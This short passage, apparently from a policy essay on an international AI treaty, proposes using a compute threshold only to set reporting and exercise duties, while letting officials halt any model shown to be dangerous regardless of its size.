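Negotiators could make less depend on the threshold. They could use it to decide which developers must report their work and which data centres take part in exercises, but require every party to be able to halt any model, whatever its size. The official would then need evidence that a model was dangerous, without having to show that it was large enough. If another government supplied the evidence, the treaty could require the official to give reasons for refusing within the same 12 hours. The two governments might still disagree about whether that particular model was dangerous, but the official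 would have the power to halt it while they argued.
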